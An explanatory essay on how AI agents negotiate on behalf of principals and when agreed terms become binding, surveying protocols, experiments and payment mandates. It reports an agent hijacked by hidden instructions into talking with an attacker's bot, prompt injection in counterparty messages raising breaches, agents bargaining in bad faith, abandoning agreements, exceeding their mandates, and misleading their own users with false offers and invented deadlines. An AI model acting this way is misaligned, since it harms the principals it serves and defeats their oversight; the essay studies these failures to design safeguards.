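A principal can also make a grant depend on the other side's answer. The café owner might allow her agent to spend £400 a month if the wholesaler takes ten per cent off. If the wholesaler's agent accepts, the café's agent gains that authority, but it still comes from the owner, because the wholesaler's agent only met the condition she set. She would need to word the condition carefully, because a wholesaler could raise its price before applying the discount.

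### When the other side opens its own system

The case is harder if the wholesaler agrees, as part of the deal, to let the café's agent change delivery dates directly in the wholesaler's system. The agent then gains through negotiation a power that the café could never have given it.

This agreement does contain a grant, but it covers only the wholesaler's resources. The wholesaler's agent could make that grant only if the wholesaler had authorised the agent to open the delivery system to customers. If the wholesaler had authorised its agent only to discuss prices, the offer of access would be as defective as an unauthorised discount.

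The access doesn't widen what the café's agent may do on the café's behalf either. Suppose the delivery system has a button that upgrades an order to premium beans. The wholesaler permits the café's agent to press it, but the café owner has not authorised the extra cost. In Armesto and Kolb's notation, the set $A$ of actions open to the agent has grown while the conditions on those actions have stayed the same. The access also gives the café's agent no authority to act *for* the wholesaler, so the agent can't use the system to promise beans to the bakery next door.

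Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, make this separation a design requirement. They propose a protocol through which a nuclear regulator's agents and a reactor developer's agents would exchange the information needed for a licence. Each organisation keeps a private store of knowledge, decides alone what to disclose from it, and signs every disclosure. Both add to a shared record that nobody can rewrite. The developer can let the regulator's agent see a valve design without gaining access to the regulator's internal deliberations.

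An offer of access can also be a trap. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, uses the term "substrate escape" for inducing an agent to work outside the systems that its organisation governs. It cites a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent set up a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker's bot. The report recommends limiting an agent to an approved list of services and treating any link from a counterparty as information rather than as an instruction. By that standard, the café's agent should need its owner's permission before it accepts the wholesaler's offer.

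The two parts of such an agreement can end at different times. The wholesaler controls its own system and can lock the café's agent out at any time. If it promised access for a year, locking the agent out early breaks that promise, and the wholesaler may owe the café something, but the promise doesn't entitle the café's agent to keep using the system.

### Bids, proposals and commitments

In 1980, Reid Smith introduced the Contract Net Protocol, in which programs negotiate to share out work in a distributed computer system. One node, the manager, announces a task. Nodes that could do it send bids, and the manager awards the task to the best bidder, which becomes the contractor. A contractor can split its task and announce the parts in the same way, so one node can be a contractor for one task and a manager for another.

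If the café's agent used this method, it would announce that it needed six kilograms of beans by Tuesday, collect bids from several wholesalers' agents and award the order to one. The protocol doesn't require the manager, here the café's agent, to show that it may spend anyone's money. That omission was reasonable in Smith's setting, where the nodes were cooperating on a common problem. Huang, Sheriff and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)*, make the related criticism that the Contract Net doesn't verify that a bidder can do what it claims.

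The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, later turned the Contract Net into a fixed sequence of messages. The initiator sends a call for proposals. Each participant replies with a proposal or a refusal, and the initiator accepts or rejects each proposal. Acceptance commits the participant to the task, and the participant then reports either the result or a failure.

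FIPA defined its messages by the agents' beliefs and intentions. To send a proposal sincerely, an agent must intend to do what it proposes if the other side accepts. A wholesaler cannot inspect the intentions of the café's software, so this definition is a poor basis for deciding whether anyone owes the wholesaler money.

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist who criticised this approach in the 1990s, preferred to define messages by the public commitments they create. A commitment in his account has four parts, which later work commonly writes as

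$$C(\text{debtor}, \text{creditor}, \text{condition}, \text{result})$$

The debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition is met. If the wholesaler promises the café six kilograms of beans on payment of £108, the wholesaler is the debtor, the café is the creditor, payment is the condition and delivery is the result.

Anyone who can see the relevant events can track this commitment. The wholesaler creates it by making the promise. The café meets the condition by paying, and the wholesaler then owes the beans outright. Delivery discharges the commitment. The wholesaler might instead cancel, which may leave it owing a refund or a penalty, or the café might release it from the promise. The café could also assign its claim to the bakery next door, and the wholesaler would then owe the beans to the bakery.

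A commitment gives the creditor a claim against the debtor but no power to act on the debtor's behalf. When the wholesaler fails to deliver, the café can complain or ask for its money back, but it can't send someone to take beans from the wholesaler's warehouse. The wholesaler also breaks a promise to the café if it cancels a paid delivery, whereas the café owner can revoke the mandate she granted her software without breaking any promise to it.

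Applying this account to AI agents requires care about who fills the first two positions. The agents exchange the messages, but the wholesaler owes the beans and the café receives them. A record that lists only the agents omits the parties anyone would pursue for payment.

### What newer protocols leave undefined

ACNBP, the protocol from Huang and colleagues, has ten steps.

1. The requesting agent searches a directory for agents with the capability it needs.
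2. It checks the candidates' credentials, reputations and costs, and draws up a shortlist.
3. It asks the shortlisted agents to open secure sessions.
4. Those agents reply with their security details and a fuller account of what they can do.
5. The two sides set up encrypted channels.
6. The requester accepts one provider and rejects the others.
7. The chosen provider signs a binding commitment to supply the capability on the agreed terms.
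8. The requester calls on the capability and the provider does the work.
9. The requester assesses the result and decides whether to commit or abort.
10. The participating agents and the directory update their records, including the provider's reputation.

The name of step 9 is confusing. In everyday use, "commit or abort" sounds like a decision about whether to go ahead, but here the provider has already done the work. The requester is deciding whether to accept the result. The closest thing to a commit point is step 7, just before execution. (The rule that makes agreed terms binding is the subject of the next section.)

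The distinction matters in practice in a case like document translation, Huang and colleagues' worked example. A requester that receives a poor translation can abort at step 9 and seek compensation. But if the requester's principal never authorised it to send the document to an outside company, aborting at that point is too late, because the provider has already read the document.

ACNBP defines the resulting agreement, which it calls a capability binding, as

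$$B = \langle A_R, A_P, \text{capabilities}, \text{terms}, \text{signatures} \rangle$$

where $A_R$ is the requesting agent and $A_P$ the provider. The definition has no field for either principal or for the grant that allowed its agent to sign. The protocol does include capability attestations, which are verifiable proofs that an agent can deliver a service to a stated standard, but these concern ability. Developers could put evidence of authority into the terms, and a company using ACNBP to spend money would be wise to require it.

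Agent-to-Agent (A2A), an open standard from Google, works at a more general level. As Dave and colleagues explain, an agent card lists an agent's identity, the work it accepts and any authentication scopes that limit it. Agents exchange typed messages and group them into tasks, which move through states such as "submitted", "working" and "completed". A task can pause for more input or for a person's authorisation. Finished outputs are called artifacts.

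A2A checks that messages have the right form. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, reports that A2A doesn't establish that two agents interpret a request the same way or specify how they should resolve an ambiguity. The survey gives the example of an instruction to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask which Springfield the customer meant, while A2A would deliver the instruction correctly and leave the question to whoever built the agents. Similarly, the café's agent and the wholesaler's could both accept "delivery by Friday" when one takes it to mean arrival and the other dispatch.

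A2A also doesn't determine which message binds a principal to a price, and a task can reach "completed" even if nobody had authority to start it. Dave and colleagues had to add such rules for nuclear licensing. In their version, an agent card declares which official proceedings the agent may take part in, some messages carry legal weight, and tasks stop at set points for a human decision. Agents that trade over A2A need similar rules for their transactions.

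### What organisations settle beforehand

Reid and colleagues describe three tiers of governance, which differ in how many rules the interacting agents are certain to share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Its purchasing agent and warehouse agent may negotiate over stock, but both act for the same principal, so any agreement they reach is an internal allocation and not a debt.

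Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common set of rules, either by agreement among themselves or by joining a marketplace that sets the terms. Most negotiation between businesses falls into this tier. Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, although the suppliers still negotiate through people. Open environments have no common rules except those that participants adopt voluntarily. Reid and colleagues advise organisations in this tier to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

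Federated rules should start with shared definitions. Two companies' systems may both have a field called "deadline" or "authorised" but use it differently, so Reid and colleagues want participants to define working terms such as "place order" and "authorise payment" in advance. "Authorise payment" could easily cause trouble if one company's system uses "authorised" to mean that a manager has approved a payment and the other's uses it to mean that the card has enough credit.

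Standards of conduct specify how agents may bargain. An agent might claim to have finished a job when it hasn't, or build up trust over many small deals and then break its word on a large one. Simulation studies have found agents bargaining in bad faith, and Reid and colleagues warn that such tactics can emerge while an agent is working, without anyone asking for them. So a company can promise fair dealing and still deploy an agent that bluffs. Developers can design agents to meet written standards, and arbitrators can use the same standards to decide disputes.

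Finally, the rules need to cover deals that go wrong. They should name who decides disputes and what evidence counts, and allow a period in which a party can cancel a high-value commitment. Reid and colleagues also suggest clearance periods, which delay a transaction to give the principals time to intervene, and a structured acknowledgement of the terms from both agents before either commits. These protections have drawbacks. If a café can cancel within three days of the deal, for example, the wholesaler has to hold the beans until then without knowing whether it has sold them.

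An example from Reid and colleagues shows why each side needs such rules even when both agents work as intended. A buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days, during which the buyer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in its own access system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller's agent cannot see the buyer's access system, because each organisation's controls apply only within that organisation. The buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

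If the buyer's agent had asked for confirmation before closing, the buyer could have refused. The agent didn't ask, so the seller may already have shipped the servers, and a dispute process moves only as fast as the people handling it. The agents could not have added a confirmation step mid-deal unless their principals had authorized them to agree to one.

### Experiments with negotiating agents

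Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave agents unusual freedom to trade real people's belongings. Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. Their answers became the agents' instructions. The agents then traded in Slack, the company's messaging system, without human intervention, and closed deals without asking for approval.

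In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One employee had told her agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Another employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Nothing in the account suggests that the purchase broke an instruction, and the authority he had granted in ten minutes of conversation did not rule it out.

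Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and designated only one as real. The agents in the other three also listed goods, haggled and closed deals, but nobody had to hand anything over. The offers and acceptances could look the same in all four markets, and deals in the real one took effect only because of the organisers' arrangements.

Anthropic used the simulated markets to compare models. In the two mixed markets, people whose agent ran on the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about two more deals each than those whose agent ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An Opus agent sold one person's broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair. A principal whose agent stays within its limits may therefore not know how much better another agent would have done. Anthropic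 says in a footnote that the experiment doesn't reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed.

Anthropic ran a more controlled sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and agents traded on their behalf after a short chat about what they liked to read. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings matched their person's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, and that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Both projects used volunteers from one company trading cheap goods with colleagues, so they provide little evidence about hostile counterparties or expensive mistakes.

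In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested authority much more directly, using simulated principals. Each agent received a mandate with two limits. For example, a customer seeking a refund might let the agent accept $160 or more without asking, require it to ask about offers between $140 and $160, and forbid anything lower. The agent had up to ten turns to negotiate with a scripted counterparty, and asking its principal for approval used one turn. In 30 per cent of situations, the principal tightened the lower limit at the third turn. In a tenth of the scenarios, no acceptable deal existed, so the right decision was to walk away.

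The benchmark combines each of 252 situations with seven counterparty tactics, making 1,764 scenarios. Liu ran 17 models on the 1,435 scenarios reserved for testing. A run counted as a faithful success if the agent reached the right outcome without breaching its principal's limits, acting without a required approval or disclosing confidential information. The best model did this in 75 per cent of runs and the weakest in 6 per cent. A simple rule-based agent, which Liu wrote with some knowledge of how the scenarios were made, reached 92 per cent.

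Across all the models, 48 per cent of the 13,755 agreements involved at least one breach. Many of these breaches were disclosures of private information, so the figure isn't the share of deals that agents lacked authority to make. Breaches of authority alone occurred in 2 to 23 per cent of runs, depending on the model. In these cases the agent accepted an offer it should have asked about or shared a protected document without approval. After a principal tightened the limit, 13 per cent of the agreements that followed met only the old limit, much the same mistake as in the server purchase.

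The counterparty raised the rate of breaches by 16 percentage points when it hid an instruction to the agent inside a message, but inventing a legal or policy cap on what it could offer had no measurable effect.

Liu tested only open-weight models of at most 120 billion parameters, with their reasoning switched off or set low. Frontier models may well do better, so the percentages are a poor guide to current commercial agents. The scripted counterparty was also harsher than most language models, which often fail to exploit what they learn about the other side's limit.

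Liu also tested one of the models with a check, written in ordinary code, that examined each binding action before it took effect. The check removed nearly all of the unauthorised agreements but had no effect on disclosures, because it didn't read the messages. It did not significantly improve the overall success rate. To catch an unauthorised agreement, the code only had to compare the offer with the current mandate and any approval the principal had given, regardless of how well either agent bargained.

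## When do agreed terms become an authorised workflow?

A code check like the one Liu tested can stop an agent from accepting terms that its principal never allowed. But it doesn't verify that the principal still has the money or that the other side still has the goods. Two agents with full authority can therefore agree on every term of a deal that one of their principals can't carry out.

Agreed terms become an authorised workflow at the commit point, the recorded step that makes the terms binding on the parties and allows their agents to carry them out. An authorised workflow is a set of steps whose terms, authority and resources have all passed their checks. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), a paper on testing methods, warns that "a model-generated promise is not automatically a valid commitment". Under its rules, a promise takes effect only through a procedure that the parties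 have authorised, and an action with serious consequences must first pass checks of authority, policy, resources and evidence.

*From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) gives an invented example in which an airline needs 300 hotel rooms after a flight disruption. Its agent negotiates with one hotel's agent for 120 of them for one night. The hotel asks for 640 UAE dirhams (AED) a room, the airline offers 560, and the hotel makes a final offer of 600, which the airline's agent finds acceptable. The airline could treat the rooms as booked at any of at least five moments.

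### Five candidate commit points

The simplest rule would bind the airline and the hotel as soon as both agents say yes, but an agent's yes is weak evidence of what it will do. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, calls it "agreement abandonment" when an agent publicly commits to something specific and then does something else without warning. In one example, an agent submits a final allocation of silicon and fiber that contradicts what it had told its partner.

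Even agents that keep their word may lack authority or may have agreed to different terms. Suppose the airline's compliance software approved the offer at AED 640, which allowed free cancellation, but the accepted offer, at AED 600, adds a cancellation fee. The approval and the acceptance are both genuine, but nobody accepted the terms that the software approved.

The airline could therefore wait until software on each side has checked its agent's authority against the exact version of the offer. The two sides' versions can differ. *Subjects, Not Authors* describes experiments in which a data consumer asked a provider for permissions that were wider or narrower than the published ones. The provider's system accepted all five requests but sent back agreements containing the published terms. The consumer's software compared each agreement with its own offer and rejected it. Without that comparison,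 the consumer would have held agreements on terms it had not proposed.

An agent with authority to accept offers can still overspend if it checks several hotels' offers against its limit one at a time, just as the two sub-agents refitting the kitchen could. Similarly, a hotel could promise its last rooms to more than one airline.

Reserving resources prevents this, but each party reserves them in its own records. If the deal became binding when the airline set aside its money, the airline would be counting on 120 rooms in a hotel that might already be full.

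The hotel's confirmation is a better choice because it can come after all the other checks. But until the confirmation reaches the airline, the airline has a binding deal that it doesn't know about. The hotel also needs to set rooms aside when it confirms, because otherwise it has only made another promise.

The parties could also treat the terms as binding only from the first outside effect, such as the airline sending the hotel its passengers' names. Until then either side could back out, so the hotel could resell the rooms while the airline was arranging buses. A check made only once the names had been sent would also be too late to protect the passengers' data.

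Eberhardt and Habiba make the hotel's confirmation the commit point. They design the earlier steps so that an honest hotel can confirm only after the other checks have passed.

### Offer, accept and confirm

In this procedure the agents negotiate but can't commit anyone. Each organisation runs a policy gateway, software outside the agent that checks each proposed action against the grant before the action takes effect. Only the gateway can sign commercial records, and an agent can't bypass it, even through an administrator's tool. The agent's credentials determine which identity the gateway may sign under, and the gateway refuses requests to use any other.

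The airline and the hotel have to agree beforehand which gateway can sign for which organisation, what each field in an offer means, how they will pay, and what legal effect a confirmation has. A framework agreement covers the legal effect.

The hotel's offer lists the parties, the number of rooms, the price and currency, any conditional charges, the cancellation terms and a deadline for the hotel's decision. If the hotel changes anything, it issues a new record. Each record has an address (its URI) and a content identifier (its CID), which is a hash of its contents. The airline's acceptance must include both. If someone later changes the price from 600 to 620, the record's CID will no longer match the one in the acceptance, so nobody can claim the airline accepted the new price.

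The airline's gateway then calculates its maximum exposure $E(o)$, the most that the airline could end up owing under offer $o$. Eberhardt and Habiba assume that the price covers everything for the night and that the cancellation charge can't exceed it. The exposure in dirhams is then

$$E(o) = 120 \times 600 = 72{,}000$$

If the hotel had added an uncapped charge for damage, the gateway could not have calculated a maximum and would have blocked the agent from accepting the offer by itself.

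Before accepting, the gateway checks that the agent has authority for this exact offer. It also checks that the airline can afford the offer on top of everything it already owes or may soon owe:

$$C + \sum_{r \in R} E(r) + E(o) \le B$$

$B$ is the budget, $C$ is the exposure from confirmed deals, and $R$ is the set of reservations for acceptances not yet answered.

If the condition holds, the gateway reserves AED 72,000, stores the acceptance with evidence of the agent's authority, and places the outgoing message in an outbox. It does all this and the budget check in one indivisible step, like the one the shared kitchen balance required. If the gateway crashes before sending the message, it sends the stored copy when it restarts and doesn't create a second acceptance.

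The hotel's gateway now checks that the acceptance refers to the hotel's own offer and that the airline's evidence of authority is in order. It also checks its own agent's authority and the deadline. Then it applies an inventory condition to each type of room $k$:

$$A_k + q_k(o) \le I_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

$I_k$ is the hotel's total capacity of that type, $A_k$ is the number of rooms it has already allocated, and $q_k(o)$ is the number in the offer. Suppose the hotel has 150 suitable rooms and the offer is for 120. The hotel can confirm if it has already allocated 25 rooms, since the total would be 145, but not if it has allocated 40, since the total would be 160.

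The gateway makes one final decision on each revision of the deal. It either confirms the revision and allocates the rooms in the same step, or records a closure, after which it can never confirm that revision. Both outcomes use the same slot in the hotel's database, so the gateway can record only one of them.

This works only if the gateway controls the hotel's actual room ledger. If the hotel's website sells rooms from a separate system, the gateway may confirm a room that a tourist has already booked there.

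Eberhardt and Habiba define the resulting commitment, for deal $d$ and revision $v$, as

$$\begin{aligned} \text{Committed}(d,v) \iff {} & \text{Valid}(o,a,c) \\ & \land\ a.\text{offer} = (\text{URI}(o), \text{CID}(o)) \\ & \land\ c.\text{accept} = (\text{URI}(a), \text{CID}(a)) \end{aligned}$$

Here $o$ is the offer, $a$ the acceptance and $c$ the confirmation. The second line requires the acceptance to refer to that exact offer, and the third requires the confirmation to refer to that exact acceptance. "Valid" means the three records are authentic, match on the deal, revision, parties and agreed definitions, and come with the required evidence of authority.

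When the confirmation arrives, the airline's gateway moves the AED 72,000 from reserved to committed, which leaves the total unchanged. The airline's agents may now carry out the booking, for example by sending a rooming list if the airline has approved releasing the names. Each instruction includes an identifier that combines the deal, the revision and the action, so the hotel's system can detect and ignore duplicates.

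A dishonest hotel could sign a confirmation without allocating any rooms, and the formula would still be satisfied. Whether the airline legally owes anything depends on the framework agreement, not on the formula. If that agreement required a manager to countersign any booking above AED 50,000, this booking could count as "Committed" without being legally binding.

### Three hotels and one budget

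The airline still needs 180 rooms, and it has AED 200,000 for the whole disruption. Two more hotels can supply them.

| Hotel | Rooms | Price per room (AED) | Exposure (AED) | Budget left (AED) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 600 | 72,000 | 128,000 |
| B | 100 | 580 | 58,000 | 70,000 |
| C | 80 | 650 | 52,000 | 18,000 |

Each acceptance satisfies the budget condition, and the three total AED 182,000. The airline's gateway calculates this total in its private ledger, so no hotel needs to see another's deal.

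Suppose Hotel A confirms, but a network fault delays the message until after the deadline. The airline can't distinguish this from a hotel that never decided. If its gateway treated the silence as a refusal and released the AED 72,000, the airline would have AED 90,000 to spend. Its agent might then book 120 rooms elsewhere at AED 620, for AED 74,400. When Hotel A's confirmation arrived, the airline would owe AED 256,400 for 420 rooms, and 120 of them would be empty.

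The gateway therefore keeps the reservation until it has verified either a confirmation or a closure from Hotel A. The deadline allows the hotel to close an undecided offer, but the airline can't tell from the deadline whether the hotel has done so. A newer offer doesn't cancel an acceptance already on its way, so the parties must resolve the old revision first.

This rule protects the budget but inconveniences the passengers. With AED 18,000 left, the airline can pay for only 29 replacement rooms at AED 620 each, while travellers who need 120 rooms wait for news of Hotel A. In practice, somebody would probably phone the hotel to check.

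### The blocking problem

Database designers faced this difficulty long before there were AI agents. *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes it in Two-Phase Commit, the classic method for making several databases either all apply a change or all abandon it. Each database tells a coordinator when it is prepared, and from then on it can't safely back out alone. Once every database has reported, the coordinator decides to commit and tells them all. If the coordinator fails after receiving the last report but before announcing its decision, the databases can't know whether it committed or aborted the change, and they have to wait until the coordinator is repaired.

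The airline is in much the same position after it accepts. It became prepared by reserving its money, and the hotel now makes the decision.

Gray and Lamport distinguish safety, which concerns what a system is allowed to do, from liveness, which concerns what must eventually happen. The airline's rule gives up some liveness for safety, and a better timeout would not avoid this choice. Gray and Lamport cite a theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, which implies that if messages can take any length of time and even one party may fail, no deterministic procedure can both keep the parties consistent and guarantee a decision.

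Their algorithm, Paxos Commit, reduces the problem by dividing the coordinator's job among $2F+1$ machines. It can make progress as long as $F+1$ of them are working, so one of three coordinators can fail without delaying anyone. A hotel could similarly keep its decision record on several machines, so that a single crash would not leave the airline waiting.

This would help much less against a hotel that deliberately stalls while it looks for a better offer. Gray and Lamport assume that a failed machine stops and never does anything incorrect. The airline and the hotel could let outsiders hold the decision, but both would have to trust them, and Eberhardt and Habiba leave cancellation by third parties out of their procedure.

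### What the proofs and checks cover

Eberhardt and Habiba prove three safety properties.

1. The airline's reserved and committed money together never exceed its budget. An acceptance adds to the total only after passing the budget check, a confirmation moves money from reserved to committed, and a closure can only reduce the total.
2. The hotel can't both confirm and close the same revision, because the first decision fills the only slot and nothing can replace it.
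3. Every confirmed booking keeps its money behind it, even if messages arrive late or more than once. The airline reserves the money before it sends its acceptance and releases it only after a closure, which a confirmed revision can't have.

The proofs assume that records are authentic, that both gateways are trustworthy, and that every program with access to the money or the rooms follows the same rules. They also assume that the ledgers survive crashes and handle competing changes as if they came one at a time, and that the budget stays fixed. The proofs do not cover amendments, final payment or permanent loss of data.

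Eberhardt and Habiba also wrote a small model of two simultaneous deals and used a program to explore every state the model could reach. Three versions of the model had 448, 448 and 576 states, and none violated the properties. When they removed the budget or inventory check, the model overcommitted money or rooms. When they let the airline release its money at the timeout, a confirmed booking could lose its funding. In separate tests, their code rejected all 13 mandates they had altered.

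The model leaves out varying prices, signature checks, and the rule that a buyer can't accept a revision after seeing its closure. The state counts therefore support the procedure's logic but don't verify a full implementation.

No full implementation exists yet. Eberhardt and Habiba built a sandbox in which agents exchange signed records and start tasks for one another. They have specified the commercial gateways but not built them, and no airline or hotel has traded through them. They acknowledge that the safety comes from familiar database techniques, which would work with other ways of carrying the messages.

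### Proposed, valid and approved

Agents inside one organisation have no counterparty to confirm anything, but they still need to know which of one another's outputs they may act on. A list of goods to ship, for example, might be a finished instruction or a draft. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for running teams of agents that gives every shared value a status.

When an agent produces a value, XFlow records it as "proposed". The value becomes "validated" if the agent was allowed to propose it and it has the right form. It becomes "committed" only when it also satisfies a commit policy, and other agents can then rely on it. The "auto" policy commits a valid value immediately, while "requires_human" holds a valid value, such as a delivery manifest, until a person approves it. If the person rejects it, XFlow marks it invalid.

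XFlow can also hold back actions. Li and colleagues tested it on $\tau^3$-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents must follow a company's procedures while helping simulated customers. In one airline case, a customer wanted to change a passenger's name from Mei Lee to Mei Garcia. The agent asked whether Mei's date of birth was still correct. The customer said yes, added that nothing else needed changing, and said "Just update the name." The ordinary agent made the change. Li and colleagues count this as a breach because the customer confirmed the date of birth but never explicitly confirmed the name change. The agent running under XFlow asked for explicit confirmation first.

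This breach is debatable, since many people would take "Just update the name" as permission. The agent broke the airline's procedure but did what the customer wanted. The case would be more worrying if the customer had confirmed a date of birth while still deciding whether to make the change.

XFlow improved compliance in all six combinations of model and industry that Li and colleagues tested. The largest gain was in telecoms with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where compliance rose from 63.7 to 100 per cent of runs. The agent already completed 99.1 per cent of those tasks before the gain, so measuring task success alone would have hidden almost all of the non-compliance. The other five gains were between 3.5 and 8.2 percentage points, but task success fell by about two points in retail with both models.

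Li and colleagues note that checking a value's form doesn't show that the value is correct. A manifest with a wrong but properly formatted address would pass validation, and under the "auto" policy the other agents would start using it.

### Turning an approved proposal into a rule

An approval can also cover every later case of the same kind. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which a team of coding agents proposes and adopts its own working rules. If one agent keeps changing an interface (the part of a program that other code depends on) and breaking a colleague's work, another agent can propose that someone review such changes before they go into the shared code.

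In Relic, software first checks that a proposal is based on visible evidence and uses only actions that the system supports. The team can then adopt the proposal if it has at least two supporters, two different approvers, a review period of at least three scheduling steps and an adoption score of at least 0.6. Relic compiles an adopted proposal into an executable protocol, which specifies when the rule applies, who is responsible, what evidence they must supply and what happens if they don't. The rule then applies even to an agent that joins later and knows nothing about the original dispute.

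Du and colleagues trace one such rule through a run of 336 steps. The rule required agents to check interface changes against a written specification and support them with current test results. An agent proposed it at step 12, the team adopted it at step 21, and Relic first enforced it at step 26. By the end, Relic had enforced it 211 times across 12 proposed code changes, 11 of which eventually went into the shared code.

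Du and colleagues tested whether executable rules do more than written ones by giving existing rules to new agents working on new software. The agents' programs passed 25.4 per cent of behavioural tests with no rules, 34.6 per cent with the rules as text, and 41.2 per cent when Relic also enforced them. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain over text is 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points, so enforcement probably helped, but by how much is uncertain. In the main experiment, teams that could adopt rules delivered more working software than similar teams that couldn't, but used about 7.3 million tokens per run, compared with 4.3 million.

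Adopting a rule doesn't give the agents any new authority. The actions available in Relic stay fixed, so a rule can make a review more urgent or block a change, but it can't let the team take an action the developers left out. The developers also decided that two agents' approvals should be enough.

### Who gives the final yes

Requiring two approvers protects against one agent's mistake, though probably less than it would among people. In the main Relic experiment, all the agents on a team ran on the same model, so a second approver may well miss the same errors as the first.

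Approvers may also fail to respond. If an eligible proposal in that experiment had waited at least 24 steps, the software could supply the missing approvals itself. The airline's gateway, by contrast, never treats silence as an answer. The shortcut is tolerable for a team of coding agents, which can amend or retire a bad rule later, but it would be reckless for a payment.

Asking a person each time helps because people notice things no rule mentions, such as a hotel's terrible reviews. But the person usually depends on the agent to describe the deal. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used 11,200 negotiations to compare agents working alone with agents that consulted a user. Another language model played the user, who had to consent to the final deal but couldn't see the messages between the two agents.

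Agents misled or pressured their own users in 14.3 per cent of games. One agent reported that the other side was offering $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. A language model identified these cases, so the percentage is approximate.

Having a user improved the results by 13.7 per cent on average. When the user replied only with stock phrases such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared and the bad behaviour continued. A person who approves whatever the agent suggests therefore adds little protection. An approval screen that took the price and terms directly from the offer record would help, because the person wouldn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

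A rule approved in advance avoids that dependence, because the gateway can read the figures directly from the offer. It also works when nobody is free to study each hotel's terms, such as at three in the morning when an airline has 300 stranded passengers. But it covers only what its author thought of. A rule about price and budget would let the agent book 120 rooms two hours from the airport, unless it also limited the distance.

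## How does a standing instruction become permission for one purchase?

Suppose the café owner asks her agent to buy two concert tickets close to the stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000 in total. She then goes to bed. When the tickets go on sale, the box office needs permission to sell her two particular tickets at a particular price, and her instruction specifies neither.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google introduced in 2025, handles this with signed mandates. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which covers version 0.2, gives a very similar ticket request as an example.

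### Checkout Mandates and Payment Mandates

A Checkout Mandate authorises the agent to buy particular goods and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate authorises the agent to pay for them and goes to the credential provider (the service that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. These companies receive a hash of the checkout instead of its contents, so they can match the payment to the purchase without learning what the user is buying.

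Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate authorises one finalised checkout. Under AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the companies that check mandates always receive closed ones. If the user is away when the agent buys, these companies also receive the open mandates so that they can compare the two.

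AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model as a potential attacker, including the user's own shopping agent. The agent can draft a mandate, but a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app or a confirmation screen on a phone, has to show it to the user and get her consent. The trusted surface must not contain a language model, and every check of a mandate must run in deterministic code.

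### When the user is there to approve

The agent assembles a basket with the merchant, which returns a signed checkout listing the goods and the price. By signing, the merchant indicates that it will fulfil the order on those terms. The agent chooses a payment method from the credential provider, drafts both mandates and includes a hash of the checkout in each.

The trusted surface then shows the user the final purchase, and she approves it, for example with her fingerprint. The surface signs both closed mandates and returns them to the agent. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token limited to this purchase. The agent passes the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with its current checkout and starts the payment. Its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to the same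 checkout. Finally, the merchant and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

If the merchant raises the price after the user approves it, the hash no longer matches and the purchase fails, much as with the hotel's altered offer. Otherwise this mode offers little that an ordinary online checkout doesn't, and AP2's designers acknowledge that one can often be used instead.

### When the user is away

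Version 0.2 added the mode that the café owner needs, in which she approves conditions beforehand and the agent completes the purchase alone.

1. The agent tells her what it thinks she wants and drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate.
2. The trusted surface shows her the conditions, obtains her approval and signs both open mandates. Each includes the agent's public key, so that no other software can use it, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
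3. She leaves.
4. The agent finds suitable tickets, and the box office sends it a signed checkout.
5. The agent confirms that the open mandates cover this checkout. It then drafts the closed mandates and signs them with its own key.
6. The credential provider receives both Payment Mandates, checks the closed one against the open one and issues a payment token.
7. The box office receives the token and both Checkout Mandates, makes its own comparison and starts the payment.
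8. The payment processor checks that the token, the mandates and the checkout belong together, and the agent receives the two receipts.

Because a manipulated model might sign anything, AP2 suggests that ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. A company that receives a condition it doesn't recognise must treat it as unmet. The company can then ask for the user to return and approve the final checkout herself.

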